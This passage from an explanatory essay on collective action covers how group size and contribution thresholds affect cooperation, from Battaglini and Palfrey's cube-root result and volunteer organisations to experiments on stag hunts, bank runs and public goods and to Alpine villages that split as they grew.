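To have a good chance of success, a group needs about k of its n members to have costs below the cutoff. With evenly spread costs, the cutoff must therefore be at least about k/n. But the cutoff also equals v times the probability of being pivotal. Even at its peak, that probability is only about 0.4/√k if k is large but still a small part of the group. (The actual number of contributors typically varies by about √k, so the chance of hitting one particular number shrinks at that rate.) Success therefore requires, approximately,

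k/n ≤ 0.4v/√k.

Multiplying both sides by n√k gives k^(3/2) ≤ 0.4vn, so the threshold can grow no faster than n^(2/3), and the required share k/n must shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/3). If a group grows a thousandfold, its threshold can grow only about a hundredfold.

Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if the required share falls faster than n^(−1/3) as the group grows, the chance of success in the best symmetric equilibrium approaches 100%. If the share falls more slowly, then beyond some finite group size the only symmetric equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes. This dividing line does not depend on the shape of the cost distribution, provided that costs near zero are possible but not too heavily concentrated. The cost cutoff for contributing falls towards zero as the group grows, so only the people with the lowest costs matter.

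A threshold of √n satisfies the condition, because the required share is then n^(−1/2), but a threshold of 1% of the group does not, because the share stays constant as n grows. Solving the cutoff equation for particular groups gives the following chances of success in the best symmetric equilibrium.

| Group size | Threshold of √n | Chance of success | Threshold of 1% | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
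| 100 | 10 | 58% | 1 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92% | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 10,000 | 0% |

The group of 10,000 needs 100 contributors under either rule, so it is the same group in both halves of the table. The cube-root condition concerns how the threshold changes as a group grows, so it cannot be applied to this group alone. In the group of 100, the rule that leads to failure as groups grow gives the better chance of success.

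Finding a critical size requires solving the cutoff equation with actual costs and benefits. For the 1% threshold, cooperation stops being a symmetric equilibrium at about 103,000 members, where the chance of success drops from almost one-half to zero. If the benefit were 0.4 instead of 0.8, this would happen at about a quarter of that size.

### Organisations that can only make requests

Olson expected large groups to need an organisation that could compel or reward their members. Battaglini and Palfrey study how much a weaker organisation could achieve. It can only ask members about their costs and then recommend to each whether to contribute. It cannot observe anyone's cost, pay contributors or punish people who refuse.

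Such a scheme is *honest and obedient* if no member can gain by lying about their cost, ignoring the recommendation, or doing both. Myerson showed in 1982 that theorists need to consider only schemes of this kind to find out what any communication scheme could achieve in equilibrium.

Suppose a community centre needs three of its ten members to give up an afternoon for an event worth 0.5 to every member. If the centre picks three at random, each member has a 30% chance of being chosen. Even a member with a cost of 1 has an expected cost of only 0.3, so everybody would agree to the draw beforehand. But a chosen member whose cost is above 0.5 would refuse to come, so the scheme is not obedient.

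In what Battaglini and Palfrey call a *volunteer-based organisation*, members first say whether they are willing to help. If fewer than k volunteer, the organisation asks nobody to contribute. If k or more volunteer, it picks exactly k of them at random. Each member it picks knows that the event will fail without them, so they come.

Getting members to answer honestly is harder. A member with a cost of 0.4 would come if asked, but may claim to be unwilling in the hope that three others will volunteer. If everyone with a cost below 0.5 volunteered, the centre would hold its event 95% of the time. In equilibrium, only members with costs below about 0.26 volunteer, and the event takes place about half the time. Without the organisation it would never take place, because the only symmetric equilibrium for ten members with these costs is that everyone refuses.

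As in games with refunds, universal refusal is still a weak equilibrium, because a lone volunteer neither gains nor loses.

### Why organising does not change the limit

As the group size n grows, the volunteer-based organisation's chance of success approaches 100% if the required share falls faster than n^(−1/3), and zero if it falls more slowly. The same cutoff applies when there is no organisation.

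To see why, suppose the average number of volunteers just meets the requirement. About half the time too few volunteer, and nobody pays. Otherwise the number usually exceeds the requirement by only a small percentage, so the organisation needs nearly all of them. A volunteer therefore pays about half the time, and organising helps roughly as much as halving everybody's costs, which changes the constant in the inequality but not the powers of n and k.

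Battaglini and Palfrey prove that no honest and obedient scheme does better in the limit. A more elaborate scheme could cancel the event unless it had several more volunteers than it needed, which might discourage people from leaving the work to others. The advantage of such refinements disappears as the group grows.

Organising can still make a great difference in a group of realistic size. In one example, the threshold for a group of n people is 0.2 × n^0.85, which is 18 in a group of 200 and about 500 in a group of 10,000. Groups of 200 or more never succeed without an organisation, but a group of 10,000 that has one still has a better than 20% chance of success.

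The same is true of the group of a million that needs 1% of its members. It has no chance if unorganised, but the equation for a volunteer-based organisation gives it a chance of about 26%. With ten million members, the chance is only about 0.01%. When the chance of success tends to zero, the decline is slower than exponential if the required share shrinks as the group grows. If the share stays constant, Battaglini and Palfrey's equation implies that the decline eventually becomes exponential, although they describe it as slower than exponential in both cases.

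An organisation with the power to compel people could avoid this difficulty by choosing 10,000 of the million members at random. Each member would have a 1% chance of having to contribute and would receive a benefit of 0.8. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that very large societies need coercion or taxation to provide goods whose thresholds grow too quickly.

Members can also decide whether to set up a volunteer-based organisation, at a fixed cost per person. Beyond some size, the organisation adds too little to be worth that cost, so the group does not organise. This offers a different explanation for Olson's contrast between small, effective groups and large, ineffective ones. An organised group's prospects decline gradually as it grows, then collapse at the size where organising stops being worthwhile.

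### Many chances to join

People who can wait may learn from what others do. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), members can join in any period and see how many have joined so far. Joining is irrevocable, and members incur the cost when they join. No one receives the benefit until k members have joined, and then everyone does. Members discount the future, and the game has no final period.

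In each period of a symmetric equilibrium, members join if their cost is below that period's cutoff. The cutoff never falls. When a period ends, everyone knows that the members who have not joined have costs above that period's cutoff.

The analysis works backwards from the point at which the group needs only one more contributor. The remaining members then face a volunteer's dilemma, so universal refusal is not an equilibrium, but people with higher costs wait longer in the hope that somebody else will join. If q is the probability that nobody else joins this period, and a delay of one period multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, the member at the cutoff is indifferent when

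v − c = v(1 − q) + δq(v − c).

The left side is the payoff from joining now. The right side is the payoff from waiting. A member who waits gets the benefit without joining if somebody else joins, and otherwise joins next period.

Suppose two people remain, with v = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. Each joins at once if their cost is below 0.21, in the second period if it is below 0.32, and in the third if it is below 0.38, with the cutoff rising towards 0.8 in later periods. If at least one of them has a cost below 0.8, the group eventually gets the good, and the only waste is delay. Larger groups do better at this stage because somebody is likely to act sooner, even though each member is more inclined to wait.

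In a group of three that needs two contributors, a member who joins when everyone is refusing leaves the other two in the situation just described. The first member's expected benefit is therefore about 0.53, after allowing for the delay and the chance that both others have costs above 0.8. Anyone with a cost below 0.53 would gain by going first, so universal refusal is not an equilibrium here either.

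The argument repeats for higher thresholds. If the group needs three contributors, two more are needed after the first joins, and some people will join at that stage, so a member with a low enough cost gains by starting. Battaglini and Palfrey use this argument to prove that participation starts with positive probability in every equilibrium, whatever the group size and threshold. The lone contributor passes the test because others will see the contribution and may respond.

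This result assumes, among other things, that some people may have costs arbitrarily close to zero, because the expected reward for going first can be very small when many more contributors are needed. If the three members knew from the start that all their costs were above about 0.37, a first joiner would expect a reward smaller than their cost, and it would be an equilibrium for everyone to refuse.

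The group must also have enough time. With one period left, universal refusal is an equilibrium if the group needs two or more contributors, as in the simultaneous game. With two periods left, it is an equilibrium if the group needs three or more, since a single joiner would leave it needing at least two in the last period. In general, a deadline restores this equilibrium whenever the threshold exceeds the number of periods. Battaglini and Palfrey show that if a group needs a fixed percentage of its members, then for any deadline there is a size beyond which universal refusal is the only symmetric equilibrium.

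### Why the process can stop short

Participation always has a chance of starting, but it may not continue. Suppose the three members have costs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and nobody joins for several periods. Once the members have learned from this that all three costs are above about 0.37, a member who expects nobody else to join would lose by going first. The group can then stop cooperating permanently, although the two members with the lowest costs could provide a good worth 2.4 in total at a combined cost of 0.9.

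In larger groups, participation can stop after some people have already contributed. Each new participant brings the group closer to the threshold, which encourages the rest, but each period in which nobody joins makes it more likely that the remaining members have high costs. If the second effect outweighs the first, nobody else joins and the early participants lose their contributions.

Battaglini and Palfrey prove that when some costs exceed the benefit v and the threshold is more than 1 but less than n, every equilibrium has a positive chance of ending like this. If people kept joining until the cutoff approached v, each person left would be almost sure that the others left all had costs above v. A member with a cost just below v would then refuse to join, because the cost would nearly equal the benefit and there would be almost no chance of receiving it.

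Players who know one another's costs have less reason to give up. According to Battaglini and Palfrey, the usual loss in such games is delay rather than failure. Admati and Perry (1991) study a game in which two players take turns adding to a project until their contributions reach a threshold. Delay is usual, and efficient outcomes require demanding conditions. Marx and Matthews (2000) let everyone contribute in every period. Their equilibria also involve delay, but equilibria that eventually complete the project generally exist if finishing it brings a jump in benefits, as reaching a threshold does.

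In those games, a player who sees nobody contributing knows that the others are only waiting. When costs are private, the others may instead be unwilling to contribute, and this becomes more likely the longer nobody contributes.

Faster responses also help less when costs are private. In Gale's investment game, delay disappears as periods shrink toward zero, but in Battaglini and Palfrey's game some loss remains even when the group needs only one contributor. Members lose less by waiting through a shorter period, so each becomes less willing to act in any one period.

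### Whether time helps a very large group

The dividing line for large groups is the same as when everybody chooses only once. If the share of members needed, k/n, falls faster than n^(−1/3) as the group grows, there are equilibria in which the chance of success in the first period approaches 100%. If it falls more slowly, every member's expected payoff approaches zero in all symmetric equilibria. A large group whose threshold is √n can therefore succeed in the first period, while one that always needs 1% of its members almost never succeeds.

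The half of this result about failure holds in every symmetric equilibrium, but the half about success holds in only some of them. Even with a fixed threshold above 1, a large group may have other equilibria with a low chance of success if the periods are long enough. The limit is also consistent with the proof that participation always has a chance of starting. In the simultaneous game, a group of a million that needs 1% has exactly zero chance of success. Here the chance is positive, though it tends to zero as such groups grow.

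The second half of the proof uses the earlier work on organisations. A hypothetical coordinator asks all members for their costs and then simulates the game period by period. In each simulated period, the coordinator adds to a list the members who would have joined. After every period that ends without success, the coordinator stops with probability 1 − δ, which has the same effect on expected payoffs as discounting. When the simulation ends, the coordinator asks everyone on the list to contribute.

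This scheme gives every member the same expected payoff as the original game. Members also cannot gain by lying or refusing a request, because anyone who could would also have gained by joining at a different time in the original game. Waiting and watching can therefore achieve no more than the best scheme that relies on requests, and that scheme fails in the limit when the required share falls too slowly.

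Battaglini and Palfrey consider an uncertain threshold, where a group might succeed with somewhat fewer than k participants and is certain to succeed with somewhat more. The cube-root condition still separates success from failure, as long as the possible thresholds all grow at the same rate.

### When some costs exceed the benefit

Much of this depends on the assumption that some members' costs are higher than v. The assumption is reasonable for a protest where some people could lose their jobs, but less so for a petition that takes a minute to sign.

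If the benefit exceeds every possible cost, an organisation can pick k members at random and all of them will contribute, since each is pivotal and gains by doing so. The group then always succeeds, whatever its size. This condition helps a group without an organisation much less. In the simultaneous game, its chance of success still tends to zero if the threshold grows faster than n^(2/3). The argument that time cannot prevent a large group from failing also no longer works, because it relied on even the best organisation failing.

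In the dynamic game, the group can still fail when the benefit is slightly above the highest cost. Suppose the good is worth 1.2, the three remaining members all have costs close to 1, and two of them must join. Once one joins, each of the other two would gain about 0.2 by joining, but 1.2 if the other joined instead. When periods are very short, they wait for each other so long that the first joiner's expected discounted benefit is only about 0.34, compared with a cost of about 1. A member who expects to be the only one to join will therefore not go first.

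If the benefit is high enough relative to the highest cost, the group is certain to succeed eventually in every symmetric equilibrium. Battaglini and Palfrey show that the required benefit depends on the group's size, its threshold and the length of the periods, and that it rises without limit as the periods lengthen.

The model has enough low-cost members to start the process, but even they contribute only if they expect their contribution to help. If 2% of people instead contributed whether or not they expected it to help, a very large group that needed 1% of its members would almost always succeed.

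## What happened when group size was varied in experiments and in the field

The models disagree about group size largely because they make different assumptions about what else changes as a group grows. Experimenters who enlarge a group must likewise choose whether to keep the required number of contributors constant or the required share, because they can't do both. Suppose the five neighbours who need three contributors become ten. If they still need three, the required share falls from 60% to 30%. To keep the share at 60%, they must need six.

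Goods without a threshold raise a similar problem. Suppose each contribution is worth 5 to every member. If everyone contributes, each member receives 20 in a group of four and 200 in a group of 40. To keep that figure at 20 in the larger group, the experimenter has to cut the value of each contribution to 0.5. Members of the larger group therefore either gain ten times as much from full cooperation or make contributions worth a tenth as much to each member. No experiment can change group size alone, so two studies that find opposite effects may have changed different things along with it.

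### Four players and four thresholds

In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) kept the number of players at four and varied the threshold. Contributing cost 40% of the benefit, as in many of the earlier examples. Eighty people played eight rounds at each threshold from one to four. They had new partners in every round and learned afterwards how many people had contributed.

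| Threshold | Predicted contributions | Observed contributions | Chance of success at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 36% | 83% |
| 2 | 46% | 53% | 72% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% | 51% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% | 36% |

The predictions come from the symmetric equilibrium that is best for the players. The paper reports 76% for a threshold of three, but its equation gives 78%. The last column assumes players chose independently.

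People contributed more often when the group needed more contributors, as the theory predicts, but the increase was too small to offset the higher threshold, so groups succeeded less often. Whether high thresholds appear to encourage cooperation therefore depends on whether it is measured by contributions or by successes.

At a threshold of four, the game is a stag hunt. About 90% of Bolle and Spiller's players contributed at this threshold in the second half of the sessions, enough for a group to succeed about two-thirds of the time. Some theorists would have expected them to refuse, because they expect players to settle on the safer, or "risk-dominant", equilibrium. Refusing is safer here in the sense that a player who thought each of the other three equally likely to contribute or refuse would refuse, because the chance that all three contribute would be only 12.5%.

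Players were also more likely to contribute if they had been pivotal in the previous round, even though their new partners had no reason to act as the old ones had. They seem to have estimated their chance of being pivotal from recent experience, whereas the theory assumes they calculate it.

The experiment did not vary group size, but it supports the prediction that people contribute less often when the group needs a smaller share of its members to do so.

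### From pairs to crowds

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) compared pairs with much larger groups in a game like a stag hunt. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. Payoffs rose with the lowest number in the group and fell with the player's own number, so choosing a high number paid off only if everyone else did too. Each player earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

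In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number chosen fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7. Everyone choosing 1 and everyone choosing 7 are equilibria at both sizes. But if players considered only these two numbers, choosing 7 in a pair would have a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 when the partner was more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others would have to be more than 95% likely to choose 7.

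In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) started with pairs playing the same kind of game and slowly added players until there were twelve. Groups that began with twelve players fell to the lowest number. Some groups that had grown from pairs kept coordinating on higher numbers, provided newcomers had seen the earlier results. A group of twelve can therefore end in either equilibrium, depending on its history. In Huberman and Glance's simulation of two merging groups of six, cooperation that began before the merger also outlasted it, but only for a time.

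Group size does not always have a visible effect over a smaller range. Bolle and Spiller's review of earlier stag hunt experiments describes one by Feltovich and colleagues with groups of two to seven. When players could not communicate, between 37% and 45% contributed, and group size made no difference.

Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, argue that even groups of ten are too small to represent real crowds. They compared groups of ten with groups of about 80 in a bank-run game, in which depositors chose whether to leave their money in the bank or withdraw it. Leaving it paid best if enough others did the same, but withdrawing was safer, as in a stag hunt. Depositors also saw public announcements that were unrelated to the bank's health but that they could use as a signal to coordinate.

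The 2020 working paper reports that when staying was risky enough, the large groups always ended in a run and never coordinated on the announcements. The small groups reached various outcomes, including the best one.

Arifovic and colleagues say that theory does not predict this difference. But Van Damme and Carlsson's rule, under which players treat every number of joiners as equally likely, predicts a small one. If staying pays when at least half the depositors stay, the chance of success under this rule is 60% in a group of ten and 51% in a group of 80. When the safe payoff is between 51% and 60% of the payoff from success, the rule therefore selects staying in the smaller group but not in the larger one. Outside that narrow range, it selects the same outcome at both sizes.

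A second experiment suggests another explanation. Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination failure in experimental banks of different sizes*, found that about 40% of depositors initially withdrew in banks of every size. Large and medium banks then moved towards a run, while small ones didn't move consistently in either direction. Over the whole experiment, depositors were 12% more likely to withdraw in large banks than in small ones.

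Small and large groups can end up with different outcomes even when their members are equally likely to withdraw at the start, because the proportion who withdraw varies more in small groups. Suppose staying pays only if no more than 30% of depositors withdraw, and each depositor has a 40% chance of withdrawing in the first round. A group of ten has a 38% chance of starting with three withdrawals or fewer. A group of 80 has only about a 4% chance of starting with 24 or fewer, because the proportion who withdraw in a group that large is usually close to 40%.

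If each depositor had only a 20% chance of withdrawing, the large groups would instead be more likely to start at or below the limit. About 99% of them would do so, compared with 88% of groups of ten. As with the share of starters in a random crowd, the effect of group size depends on which side of the threshold the average falls.

The threshold matters even when group size doesn't change. In an earlier experiment by Arifovic and colleagues, described by Belotti and colleagues, banks of a fixed size were more likely to reach the good outcome if they could tolerate a larger share of withdrawals. An experimenter who changed both a bank's size and the share of withdrawals it could survive could not tell the two effects apart.

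### Opposite effects in two games without a threshold

In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) varied group size in two ways and got opposite results. In one online experiment, each person had 10 cents and could give any part of it to a common pool. Every cent given paid half a cent to each member, whatever the group's size. People gave 3.9 cents on average in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of 40.

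In the other experiment, people could keep 10 cents or give all of it up to produce 30 cents, which the other members of the group divided. In pairs, 41% gave up the money, compared with 26% in groups of eleven.

The payoffs changed differently in the two games as the groups grew. In the first, everyone receives 20 cents if all four members contribute everything, and $2 if all 40 do. In the second, everyone receives 30 cents if all contribute, whether the group has two members or eleven, because a contribution is worth 30 cents to the other person in a pair and 3 cents to each of the other ten people in a group of eleven.

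Barcelo and Capraro suggest that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, because the second game keeps the cost and total benefit of a contribution constant. But the first game keeps constant what a contribution is worth to each member, so neither result isolates the effect of size.

People who care only about their own payoff would contribute nothing in either game at any group size, so the experiment can't find a size at which non-cooperation stops being an equilibrium for them. It measures how group size affects people who also care about something else.

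A wish to raise the group's total payoff could explain the first result, because each cent given becomes a total of 2 cents for a group of four and 20 cents for a group of 40. It could not explain the second, because a contribution turns 10 cents into 30 at both sizes. Barcelo and Capraro find that a model combining concern for the total with dislike of inequality can explain both results, but the model has two adjustable parameters.

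They also test a model of Capraro's with no adjustable parameters, which assumes that people first predict how the game would go if players formed coalitions. It correctly predicts that contributions rise with group size in the first game and fall in the second, but its numerical predictions are not close to the results. For the smaller and larger groups respectively, it predicts average gifts of 0 and 3.5 cents in the first game, and cooperation rates of 50% and 0% in the second.

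The return on each contribution can determine whether larger groups contribute more or less. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2025) describes a study by Nosenzo and colleagues in which larger groups contributed more when each contribution brought every member a low return, but less when the return was high. A small group gains little from cooperating when returns are low, so the benefit of additional members may matter more in that case.

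### A good that stops growing

Many goods reach a point where further contributions add nothing. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) tested such a good with 1,195 people, who each decided once whether to join, in groups of 3 to 100. Joining cost 10 cents and added 5 cents to everyone's payoff, including the joiner's own, until ten people had joined. After that, joining cost the same but added nothing.

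Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. In Capraro and Barcelo's linear fits, it rose by about 23 percentage points as groups grew from 3 to 15 people, then fell by about 15 points as they grew from 15 to 100. The rise makes sense because a group of ten can earn more per person than a group of three. The decline also makes sense because a contributor in a large group is more likely to be the eleventh or twelfth to contribute.

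The evidence for a peak is weaker than the significance of the two lines suggests. Capraro and Barcelo split the data at a group size of 15 because cooperation was highest there, and choosing the split after seeing the results makes a rise and fall easier to find. When they fitted a single curve to the whole range, neither of its terms for group size was statistically significant.

Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, tested whether the peak would move if the good stopped growing at a different point. They set that point at ten contributors for half the participants and twenty for the other half. Every participant made choices at eight group sizes, from 40 down to 5, with two weeks between sessions. Nobody learned the results until after the last session.

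In the main analysis, which covered the 107 people who made every choice, cooperation increased with group size and showed no sign of a peak. The estimated odds of cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of five. Whether the good stopped growing at ten or at twenty made no detectable difference.

About half the participants refused in every group, and just under a tenth cooperated in every group. The effect of size therefore comes from the remaining two-fifths, who changed their choices. Because everyone faced the largest group first and the smallest last, a gradual decline in willingness to cooperate would look the same as an effect of size. Withholding the results makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

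The two studies conflict less than they seem. Capraro and Barcelo's lines imply a rise of about 19 points between sizes 5 and 15, and a fall of about 4 between 15 and 40. An experiment that stopped at 40 would find an overall increase, and one with 107 people could easily miss such a small decline. The stronger evidence against a peak near the point where the good stops growing is that moving this point from ten to twenty had no effect.

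### Repeated play with the main payoffs held fixed

In repeated games, larger groups might cooperate less either because cooperation is no longer an equilibrium or because it still is one but players are less likely to reach it. Martinez-Martinez and Normann designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

Participants played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In each game they could switch between cooperating and refusing at any moment, and they could always see what proportion of the group was cooperating. Each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average.

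In the basic version, a player earned points at a rate of 14 if everybody cooperated, 10 if nobody did, 6 as the lone cooperator and 18 as the lone refuser. To keep these payoffs the same at every group size, Martinez-Martinez and Normann had to reduce the effect of one person's cooperation on each of the others from 8 points in a pair to 1 point in a group of nine.

If players care enough about future payoffs, it is an equilibrium for everyone to cooperate until somebody refuses, then refuse for the rest of the game. How much they need to care is the same at every group size, and the games were expected to last far longer than this equilibrium requires. Universal refusal was also an equilibrium at every size.

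Cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, and cooperation by the whole group fell more sharply. Pairs and groups of three became more cooperative with practice, but groups of four or more rarely had everyone cooperating. In these larger groups, most people who cooperated at first stopped within a minute.

Both equilibria existed at every group size, so the decline must come from which one the players reached. Larger groups might find cooperation harder to reach because more players have to choose it. Suppose each player either refuses throughout or cooperates until somebody refuses. For a player who chooses to cooperate, cooperation lasts only if all n − 1 others do the same. If each of them does so independently with probability p, the chance that they all do is pⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks rapidly as the group grows.

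In the basic version, cooperating first is worthwhile if pⁿ⁻¹ is at least about 0.0017. The minimum p is therefore about 0.2% in a pair, 4% in a group of three, 12% in a group of four, 28% in a group of six and 45% in a group of nine.

The calculation predicts the direction of the effect better than its strength. Complete cooperation was already rare in groups of four, yet the calculation implies that players who thought each of the others 50% likely to cooperate should have cooperated even in groups of nine. Huberman and Glance's upper limit n* is no closer to the results, since their formula would put it at roughly 60 if players reviewed their choices once a second.

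People cooperated less when the experimenters increased either the reward for refusing alone or the loss from cooperating alone. Cooperation also fell substantially when people could choose intermediate levels with a slider. Too few players were willing to raise their own level first for the group to build trust gradually through partial contributions.

The table compares what happened to the payoffs in these studies. The third column gives the value of one contribution to each other member.

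| Study | Group sizes | Value of one contribution | Each member's payoff if all cooperate | Effect of larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelo and Capraro, common pool | 4 and 40 | Constant | Rises from 20 cents to $2 | More cooperation |
| Barcelo and Capraro, divided benefit | 2 and 11 | Falls from 30 cents to 3 | Constant | Less cooperation |
| Capraro and Barcelo | 3 to 100 | Constant up to ten contributors, then zero | Rises from 15 cents to 50, then constant | More cooperation up to 15, then less |
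| Pereda and colleagues | 5 to 40 | Constant up to ten or twenty contributors, then zero | Rises, then stops rising | More cooperation |
| Martinez-Martinez and Normann | 2 to 9 | Falls from 8 points to 1 | Constant | Less cooperation |

Cooperation rose where larger groups had more to gain in total, and fell where they only divided the same gain among more people. The findings are therefore more consistent than the headline results suggest, but the studies differ in so many other ways that payoffs may not fully explain the pattern.

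An experiment by Duffy and Xie (2016), *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, does not fit this pattern. They kept the payoff from full cooperation constant, as Martinez-Martinez and Normann did, but found more cooperation in larger groups under some conditions. In each round, they randomly divided a population of fixed size into groups. Some players were computer programs that cooperated until they encountered a refusal and then never cooperated again, and the human players knew how many of the others were programs.

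A refusal in this game spreads from group to group, and it spreads faster in groups of six than in pairs because each refuser meets more people in every round. Refusing therefore lowers a player's own future payoffs more when the groups are larger. People who played only with the programs cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs, as the theory predicts.

Cooperation fell as human players replaced the programs. People knew how the programs would react to a refusal, but could not be sure how other people would react. In Duffy and Xie's game, larger groups gave people a stronger incentive to cooperate, but uncertainty about the other players weakened it.

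### Cooperation where refusal is still an equilibrium

Observed cooperation does not show that non-cooperation has stopped being an equilibrium. In Barcelo and Capraro's groups of 40, 61% of people gave everything they had, although everyone refusing was the only equilibrium for players who cared only about their own payoffs. When Bolle and Spiller's groups needed all four members to contribute, contributions reached 90%, but a player who expected the others to refuse would still have lost by contributing.

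Cooperation can still be an equilibrium when players don't cooperate. It was one in Martinez-Martinez and Normann's groups of nine, and in the large groups of depositors that always ended in a run.

In Bolle and Spiller's experiment, a player passes the lone-contributor test only in the volunteer's dilemma, but people contributed least often in that game, at 36%. They had good reason to hope that someone else would.

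An experimenter could test this more directly with computer players that begin by refusing to contribute. Human players would know whether and how a first contribution would change the programs' behavior. If people contributed only when they expected the programs to follow, the experiment would support the models in which sequence or influence removes the non-cooperative equilibrium. Duffy and Xie's programs began by cooperating, so their experiment tested whether people would preserve cooperation, not whether anyone would start it.

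These experiments also did not test the switching size in De Sinopoli and colleagues' model. A test would have to give players slightly different estimates of the expected group size and include some people who were certain to join.

### Villages that split in the Italian Alps

Evidence on much larger groups over much longer periods comes from Trentino, a region of the Italian Alps where villagers managed forests and pastures in common. Casari and Tagliapietra (2018), in *Group size in social-ecological systems*, studied how large these groups were, using 248 documents that list who attended village assemblies in 156 communities between 1249 and 1801.

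Only heads of households could vote, so Casari and Tagliapietra estimated how many people used the commons. They adjusted the number of voters for likely absences and multiplied the result by 4.5, their estimate of average household size. By this measure, the average group had 176 members and the median group had 140.

Average group size changed little over the period, even though the region's population more than doubled. Casari and Tagliapietra explain in Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* that communities that grew too large split into two or more independent ones. Small groups also tended to grow and large groups to shrink. Of the smallest groups that appear in the records more than once, 73% had stayed the same size or grown by the next record, compared with 34% of the largest. Groups of about 150 tended neither to grow nor to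 shrink.

This is what one would expect if cooperation could not last above a certain group size. As the population rose, groups would approach the limit and divide, so the number of groups would grow while their average size stayed about the same. Such a limit would also fit the finding that the type of resource made little difference to group size, since groups that mainly used forest were about as large as those that mainly used pasture.

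But a stable average does not prove that such a limit exists. In Casari and Tagliapietra's own model of splitting, cooperation never fails. Organised groups of every size manage the commons equally well, and they split only to save on the cost of organising themselves. Suppose running an organisation has a fixed cost F, plus a cost of n² for a group of n people. Splitting the group in half then reduces the total cost if

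F + n² > 2F + 2(n/2)², or n > √(2F).

If F is 20,000, for example, a group gains by splitting once it has more than 200 members, and each half then begins with about 100. Group sizes would stay within a stable range even though a group of 300 could also cooperate. The villagers did find that large meetings had drawbacks. In its 1480 charter, the community of Arco complained that repeatedly assembling everyone would be "burdensome and harmful".

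*Group size in social-ecological systems* covers only communities that were functioning well, so it cannot show whether large groups failed more often than small ones. Restricted membership may also explain the stable average. Some residents had no right to use the commons, and members could have kept their group small by refusing to admit newcomers as the village grew.

Part of the tendency to return to 150 could be an effect of measurement. When group size is estimated from attendance, an unusually high turnout makes that year's estimate too large, and the next estimate would probably be smaller even if the group had not changed. Large groups would therefore seem to shrink, and small ones would seem to grow after a poorly attended assembly, though this would not explain why the average stayed stable for centuries.

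The figure of 150 also does not correspond to n in the earlier models, because it is a number of people, and only heads of household voted on the rules. At 4.5 people per household, 150 people make up about 33 households. The estimate of household size is uncertain. If the average household had 3.5 or 5.5 people, the average group would have had about 137 or 215 members instead of 176.

Groups elsewhere have settled at different sizes. Casari and Tagliapietra took 84 cases of shared fisheries, irrigation systems and other resources in 27 countries from an existing database. The median group had 109 members and the average was 235. Irrigation groups averaged 312. In a Chinese forest reserve, the groups that monitored the forest best had only eight or nine households, or about 30 people. Any upper limit on the size of a cooperating group probably varies from group to group.

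The stable average size of villages in Trentino shows that few remained well above 150 people, but it does not show whether cooperation would have broken down if more had. Testing that would require records from villages that grew that large without splitting. If their members used up the forest or stopped following the rules more often than members of smaller villages did, that would be evidence of a limit.
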